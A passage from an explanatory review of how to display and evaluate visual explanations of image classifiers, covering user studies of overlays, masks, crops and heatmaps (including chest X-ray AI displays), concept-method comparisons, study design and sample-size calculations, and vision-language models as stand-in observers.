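Half the participants said that sliders for hiding less important parts made the explanations less overwhelming. Labels that appeared under the pointer, such as the name of a bird's body part, were even more popular. People found that these labels made it easier to connect the highlighted pixels with parts of the bird, and they preferred the labels to the static version.

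The third kind of interaction let people edit the bird, for example by changing a red wing to blue, and watch the prediction and explanation change. Six menus with two options each produced 64 possible birds. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and several had trouble telling which edit had caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying another. But editing also helped six people correct their understanding of a static explanation that had confused them.

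The researchers recommend a well-chosen starting view, controls that do not affect one another, and a limited set of possible results. In the railway example, one slider could move the person away from the track while everything else stays fixed. None of the interactive versions significantly changed how well people felt they understood the model, and people's preferences do not show whether their conclusions were more accurate.

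### Outlines, heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

Medical imaging allows a more controlled comparison, because radiologists can read the same X-ray with the same AI result drawn in different ways. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023), Hong, Hwang and colleagues asked five trainee radiologists to read 249 chest X-rays three times, at least a month apart. The AI marked suspected abnormalities with an outline and a confidence score, with a heatmap whose colour showed the confidence, or with both.

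| Display | Abnormal X-rays correctly identified | Individual abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and score | 68.2% | 63.9% |
| Heatmap | 70.3% | 66.8% |
| Both | 71.5% | 67.5% |

The combined display was significantly better than the outline on both measures, but not significantly better than the heatmap. The gain was small, about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays identified per reader, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The trainees also found the combined display the most tiring. The AI alone identified 84.6% of the abnormal X-rays, so the trainees must have rejected many of its correct marks, and the better display reduced those rejections only a little.

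A picture may not be necessary when the AI can name its finding. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, tested three displays with radiologists looking for lung nodules and masses: text alone, text with a confidence score, and text with both a score and an image overlay. Text alone significantly improved detection compared with no AI. Radiologists had 25 seconds per case, which may have been too short to make full use of the more complex displays. They also did not perform best with the display they preferred.

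Preferences also differ between professions. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred colour heatmaps, while 69% of radiologists preferred greyscale ones. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to switch the heatmap on and off over the image at its original size.

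These comparisons help in choosing between kinds of overlay, but they do not show how masks or crops would perform. The radiologists were also trying to find disease in the patient rather than check a classifier, and a display that helps with finding disease may not show what the AI relied on.

### What extra panels cost

Every added panel takes time to read and can make observers tired or less sure of what they are seeing. It can also reveal the answer to another panel. Müller excluded two of the 33 participants from the label analysis because they had described the full photograph instead of the snippets. This mistake was easy to detect because their labels did not fit the snippets, but if a crop and a photograph both show a dog, nobody can tell which one an observer used to answer "dog".

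Showing the panels in stages reduces this problem. The observer first sees the crop alone and writes down what it shows, then sees the row of similar crops, and finally the overlay on the full photograph. The overlay comes last because people cannot forget the photograph once they have seen it. Captions also belong in the last stage. Müller suggests that a phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people notice what varied pictures have in common, but it would also tell them what to look for.

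Several of the radiologists interviewed wanted to form their own impression before seeing the AI's result. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that marks visible from the start may change how a radiologist searches an X-ray, while marks that appear later leave time for the usual search.

Two panels made from the same calculation can also seem to confirm each other. If software thresholds a saliency map to make a crop and colours the same map to make an overlay, both will point to the bottle even if the map is wrong. Only a separate test of the model, such as hiding the bottle, can provide independent support.

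### Which display to use

The table lists the simplest display likely to answer each question, and what to add when that display is not enough. Some of these recommendations are based on reasoning about what each format removes, because no experiment has compared all the formats on every question.

| Question | Start with | Reason | Add if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the model look? | Overlay on the full photograph | Shows marked and unmarked parts together | A switch to remove the colour |
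| What pattern did it respond to? | Crops from several photographs | The shared pattern stands out | A map of the pattern in the current photograph |
| Can people recognise the region by itself? | One mask or crop, without a label | Nothing else supplies the answer | The full photograph, after they have answered |
| Is the region enough for the model? | In-place mask with the model's score | Keeps size and position unchanged | The same region with a different fill |
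| Does the model rely on the background? | Overlays on several photographs with different backgrounds | Shows whether the marks keep falling outside the object | Scores with the object hidden and with the background hidden |
| Does it use distance or direction? | Whole scenes, or wide padded crops that include both things | Keeps the relation visible | Pairs of pictures that differ only in the relation, with scores |
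| Do its examples share something irrelevant? | Whole scenes in a row | Tight crops would hide a repeated background | A list of shared features and how common each is in the dataset |
| Does a missing feature matter? | A highlighted example in another photograph | The original has no pixels to mark | A caption saying that the feature is absent from the original |

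## Running a fair comparison of formats

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same regions as overlays, in-place masks and crops, though a few come close. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* drew the same maps in three ways, but always kept the full photograph in view. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* compared segments masked in place with cropped ones, but showed them to a network rather than to people. *Interactivity x Explainability* paired every type of explanation with every way of presenting it, but used a different photograph for each of the 12 combinations to stop participants learning from one to the next. A display could therefore have done well because its photograph was easy.

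Studies that compare explanation methods are much more common than studies that compare formats. They are poor evidence about formats, because changing the method usually changes which regions are shown and may also change how they are drawn.

### When the method and the display change together

In the human study by Grobrügge and colleagues, 41 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose which of five candidate concepts from the same class best matched the highlighted region. Each person answered 15 questions, five each for ACE, MCD and HU-MCD, the researchers' own extension of MCD. They were right 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.93% with ACE and 31.22% with MCD.

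ACE divides photographs into regions along visible edges. MCD sorts the cells of the network's coarse grid, which produces blocky regions that can cut across objects. HU-MCD uses Segment Anything, a program trained on outlines that people had approved or drawn, so its regions tend to be recognisable objects and parts. The researchers also followed each method's own details when generating its explanations, so the drawings may have differed too. The 27-point gap between HU-MCD and ACE could come from the concepts, the outlines or the drawing, and the study cannot separate these causes.

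Some concepts were also harder to tell apart. Participants called 50.34% of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 45.66% of ACE's, but they matched MCD's less often. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar to one another. A person could therefore recognise several concepts as fur without knowing which one a new picture matched.

The scoring is also unclear, because participants could choose up to three candidates, or none, and the researchers do not say how they scored answers with more than one choice. The published percentages equal 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205. This is consistent with marking each answer right or wrong, but it does not show what counted as right. The researchers treated 20% as chance, which is correct for someone who picks one candidate at random, and excluded anyone who scored less. If they accepted any set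 of choices that included the right one, ACE's 42.93% could be worse than picking three candidates at random, which would score 60%.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, reused the protocol with 58 people and replaced HU-MCD with their own method.

| Method | Grobrügge and colleagues | Elisha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 70.24% | 72.13% |
| ACE | 42.93% | 58.47% |
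| MCD | 31.22% | 34.32% |

ACE scored 15.5 points higher in the second study than in the first, a larger difference than the 11.7 points between ACE and MCD in the first study. Both studies explained a ResNet-50, but they used different participants and drew their classes differently. A researcher therefore cannot compare mask scores from one study with crop scores from another and attribute the difference to format, even if the protocols match.

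The significance tests in *ConEx* are also hard to interpret. The gap between ACE and MCD was twice as large as in the earlier study, and there were more participants, but the p-value was almost the same (0.028 versus 0.029). The percentages are probably a better guide than the p-values.

ConEx has an advantage unrelated to display. A language model first lists visual attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears", and another program then outlines them in photographs. People may find these concepts easier to match because each one began with a name.

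### One display for every method

*VisionLogic* compared its own concept method with ACE and CRAFT. It drew boxes around the regions from all three, which removed one source of confusion, differences in how the regions were marked. The researchers recruited 531 people for a prediction test, and 465 passed the checks. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. They studied 5, then 10, then 15 training images, and after each batch they predicted the model's answers for seven images without explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three batches.

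| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Simple saliency map | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE, in boxes | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT, in boxes | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic, in boxes | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

On huskies and wolves, VisionLogic did significantly better than every other condition. On otters and beavers, it beat ACE and CRAFT but was not significantly better than no explanation. People without explanations already got 89% right, which left little room for improvement. The differences on foxes were not significant.

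CRAFT's result suggests that a common display may not suit every method equally. In the earlier test by Fel and colleagues, people who saw CRAFT's crops did much better on huskies and wolves than people who saw no explanation. In the later study, which used boxes in full photographs, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than the no-explanation group. The boxes may have made the shared pattern harder to spot than it was in a row of crops, but the later study also had new participants and reran the methods on adapted datasets, so the drop may have another cause. Researchers would have to test each method in each display to find out whether the boxes made CRAFT's result worse.

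Regions drawn in the same style can still differ in size. In a separate check on 100 photographs per model, VisionLogic's boxes covered a median of 24% of the picture for one network and 46% for another. A larger box is more likely to include the important detail, but it shows less precisely where that detail is.

### Designing the displays

A study of formats should keep the method fixed and change only the display. The simplest way is to compute the regions once, save them, and draw every display from them.

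Masks and crops often show different amounts of the photograph. If the green bottle fills 70% of its box, a rectangular crop shows 43% more pixels than a mask that follows the bottle's edge. The researcher can remove this difference by showing the whole box in both formats. For an overlay, the researcher can match only the marked area.

Size on the screen can also distort the results. If the 1024-pixel photograph is displayed at 512 × 512, the bottle is 80 pixels wide and 164 tall. A crop enlarged to fill the same frame makes it 250 wide and 512 tall. People might read the label better in the crop only because the bottle is about three times as tall.

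Five conditions would separate these effects. Each one in the table changes one main thing from the row above.

| Condition | Change from the row above |
|---|---|
| Full photograph, unmarked | Starting point |
| Full photograph with a thin box around the region | Marks the region |
| In-place mask that shows the contents of the box | Hides the context |
| Crop at the same size, centred in the frame | Removes the original position |
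| Crop enlarged without changing its proportions | Magnifies the region |

The overlay here is a thin box because colour would also change the detail inside the region. Researchers can add a coloured heatmap as a sixth condition. The mask and the two crops should have the same fill.

### Choosing the questions

A recognition test cannot fairly compare overlays with masks and crops, because people who see an overlay can answer from the rest of the photograph. A prediction test avoids this problem if each group learns from one format and everyone is then tested on the same unmarked photographs. Any difference between the groups' results must then come from what they learned or from chance differences between the people in them.

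Both kinds of test need two baselines. In a prediction test, one group studies the full photographs and the model's answers without any explanation. Another group sees only the test photographs, with no training, to measure how many answers people get right by assuming the model's answers would match their own. In a recognition test, one baseline uses the full photograph to estimate the best score people are likely to reach. The other uses a blank frame with the same answer options to measure how often people guess correctly without a picture.

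The wrong answers should be plausible for the region on display, because people in the first experiment by Müller and colleagues could often find the right answer by ruling out the others. The simplest design allows one answer per question and includes a "don't know" option. If people may choose several answers, the researcher should decide on the scoring beforehand and report how many answers people chose in each format.

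No observer should see the same photograph twice, even in different formats, because people may remember it. In a recognition test, the researcher can rotate the formats across three groups of observers. With 21 photographs in three sets of seven, one group sees the first set as overlays, the second as masks and the third as crops, and the formats shift by one set for each of the other two groups. Every photograph then appears in every format, but each person sees it only once. Rotation does not work well for a prediction test, because people cannot forget what they learned about the model from the first format.

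Accuracy, confidence and time need separate scores. Two formats might both produce 70% correct answers, while one makes people much more confident in their mistakes. Asking for confidence after every answer lets researchers compare how confident people are when they are right and when they are wrong. For time, the median is safer than the mean, since a single interruption can add several minutes to one participant's time. A faster format is no improvement if people gave up and guessed.

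Excluding participants can also bias the comparison. *VisionLogic* ended each test with a picture from the training set and removed people who answered it wrongly. If a confusing format makes more people fail such a check, those who remain will be unusually attentive and the format will look better than it is. Reporting how many people were excluded for each format would reveal this.

### How many people to recruit

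Suppose 90 people take part, 30 for each of three formats, and each person judges 20 images. Each format then has 600 answers, of which about 70% are correct in this example. If all the answers were independent, the variance of a format's score would be about 0.7 × 0.3 / 600 = 0.00035.

They are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The within-person correlation measures how much more alike two answers from one person are than two answers from different people. With m answers per person and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by this factor:

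1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 20 images and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The rest of the calculation is:

- variance of one format's score: 0.00035 × 1.95 = 0.00068
- standard error of the difference between two formats: √(2 × 0.00068) = 0.037
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 0.037 = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points

If people got 74% right with crops and 68% with masks, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in favour of masks to 13 in favour of crops. A researcher who treated all the answers as independent would calculate a margin of error of only 5 points and wrongly call the result significant.

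A study of this size would also miss many real differences. If the true difference were 7 points, the study would find a significant result only about half the time. The difference would have to be about 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing all three pairs of formats requires a stricter significance threshold, which widens the margin of error to almost 9 points.

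A correlation of 0.05 may be optimistic. The spread of participants' scores in *VisionLogic* implies correlations of very roughly 0.02 to 0.12 for the foxes and 0.08 to 0.24 for the huskies and wolves. The table shows how the margin depends on the correlation and the size of the study.

| People per format | Images per person | Correlation | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.05 | 7.2 points |
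| 30 | 20 | 0.15 | 10.2 points |
| 30 | 20 | 0.24 | 12.2 points |
| 30 | 40 | 0.05 | 6.3 points |
| 60 | 20 | 0.05 | 5.1 points |

Doubling the number of people helps more than doubling the number of images, although both produce 1,200 answers per format. Rotating people through the formats helps even more. If all 90 people judge seven images in each format, each person's results can be compared across formats, and the margin falls to about 5 points with a correlation of 0.05. This assumes that people who do well with one format do equally well with the others, and that seeing one format does not change how they read the next.

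These margins apply only to the photographs in the study, because crops might help with bottles but not with landscapes. If the difference between two formats varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points, using only 20 photographs introduces a further standard error of 15 / √20 = 3.4 points. Including this error widens the margin for photographs in general from 7 points to about 10. Drawing each person's 20 images from a pool of several hundred would reduce the added error, and the analysis should allow for differences between images as well as between people.

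The calculation also works poorly when scores are close to 100%. *VisionLogic* used rank-based tests instead of the usual comparison of averages because many of its participants had nearly perfect scores. A small pilot study can identify photographs that are too easy.

### Why people may not prefer the display that helps them

The format people find clearest may not be the most useful one, so asking their opinion may not replace testing them, though it would be much easier. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency-map methods in a study with 166 people, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they looked at three photographs of one class with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more photographs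 it would classify correctly.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two methods, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the maps or how much they trusted them. Average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5 in every group.

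One likely reason is that each person saw only one kind of map and had nothing to compare it with. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. People may also misjudge their own understanding. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they understood well how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier, but participants then got more than a third of their predictions wrong. A map can also satisfy people because it is easy to look at, even if it lacks the information they need for the prediction task.

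The researchers' own prediction was wrong too. Before collecting data, they expected guided backpropagation to do best, because it draws edges and they thought human vision favoured edges over surfaces. It also scored best on four of the seven automated measures they calculated, but a different method helped people most.

This study does not show which drawing style is best, because each explanation method used a different one. Grad-CAM appeared as a smooth map from cold to warm colours, LIME as separate highlighted sections, and guided backpropagation mostly as edges. Grad-CAM may have helped because it found more useful regions or because its maps were easier to read.

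Ratings of speed need particular care. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated whether each display would speed up a diagnosis. Boxes averaged 3.36, no explanation 2.64 and heatmaps 2.06. The researchers concluded that heatmaps slow diagnosis down, but the ratings show only that people expected or felt this, and measured diagnosis times might rank the displays differently.

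Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will tolerate a display, because a format that improves accuracy by two points will not help much if people switch it off.

### Language models as stand-in observers

Researchers have begun to use language models that accept images in place of people, because the models can answer thousands of test questions without fatigue. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra to interpret features, which are individual patterns that a vision network's internal numbers can be split into. They showed the model example photographs of birds in which a feature was strongly active, with the active areas marked, and asked it which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The two new photographs were similar overall, and guessing would be right half the time.

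GPT-5.6-Terra was right 67.0% of the time when coloured contours marked the active areas and 70.6% of the time when a red-to-blue overlay did, across 200 features and 1,000 pairs of photographs. When it also saw versions of the examples with the feature weakened and strengthened, the scores rose to 70.5% with contours and 72.1% with the overlay. Gu and colleagues suggest that an overlay distinguishes strong from weak areas more clearly, especially when much of the picture is active.

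The 3.6-point difference is small for a test of this size, where the 95% margin would be about 4 points if the two sets of answers were independent. Both displays used the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair could narrow that margin, but each feature supplied five pairs, which could widen it. The paper also reports 63.4% for what seems to be the same overlay condition in another test with 200 features, and 66.3% for the full set of 1,000 features. The overlay's score therefore varied by more than the difference between the two formats.

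Even if GPT-5.6-Terra reliably did better with overlays than with contours, that would not show that people do too. The model was told that redder areas were more active, and it could compare all the examples without remembering them. People may overlook a faint tint, confuse it with the colour of a bird's feathers, or get bored after fifty birds. Machines and people can also differ greatly on partly hidden pictures, as Müller and colleagues found with indoor scenes. Neither display in Gu and colleagues' test hid any of the photograph, so the result is not evidence about masks or crops.

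A language model is more useful for preparing a study. It can try each question with a blank frame, which may expose answer options that give the answer away, and it can flag photographs that are too easy in every format. To test whether it could do more, a researcher could give the model and a few dozen people the same questions in the same formats. If the same pictures were difficult for both, and the formats ranked in the same order, the model could help narrow many similar displays to the best two or three, which people would then test.
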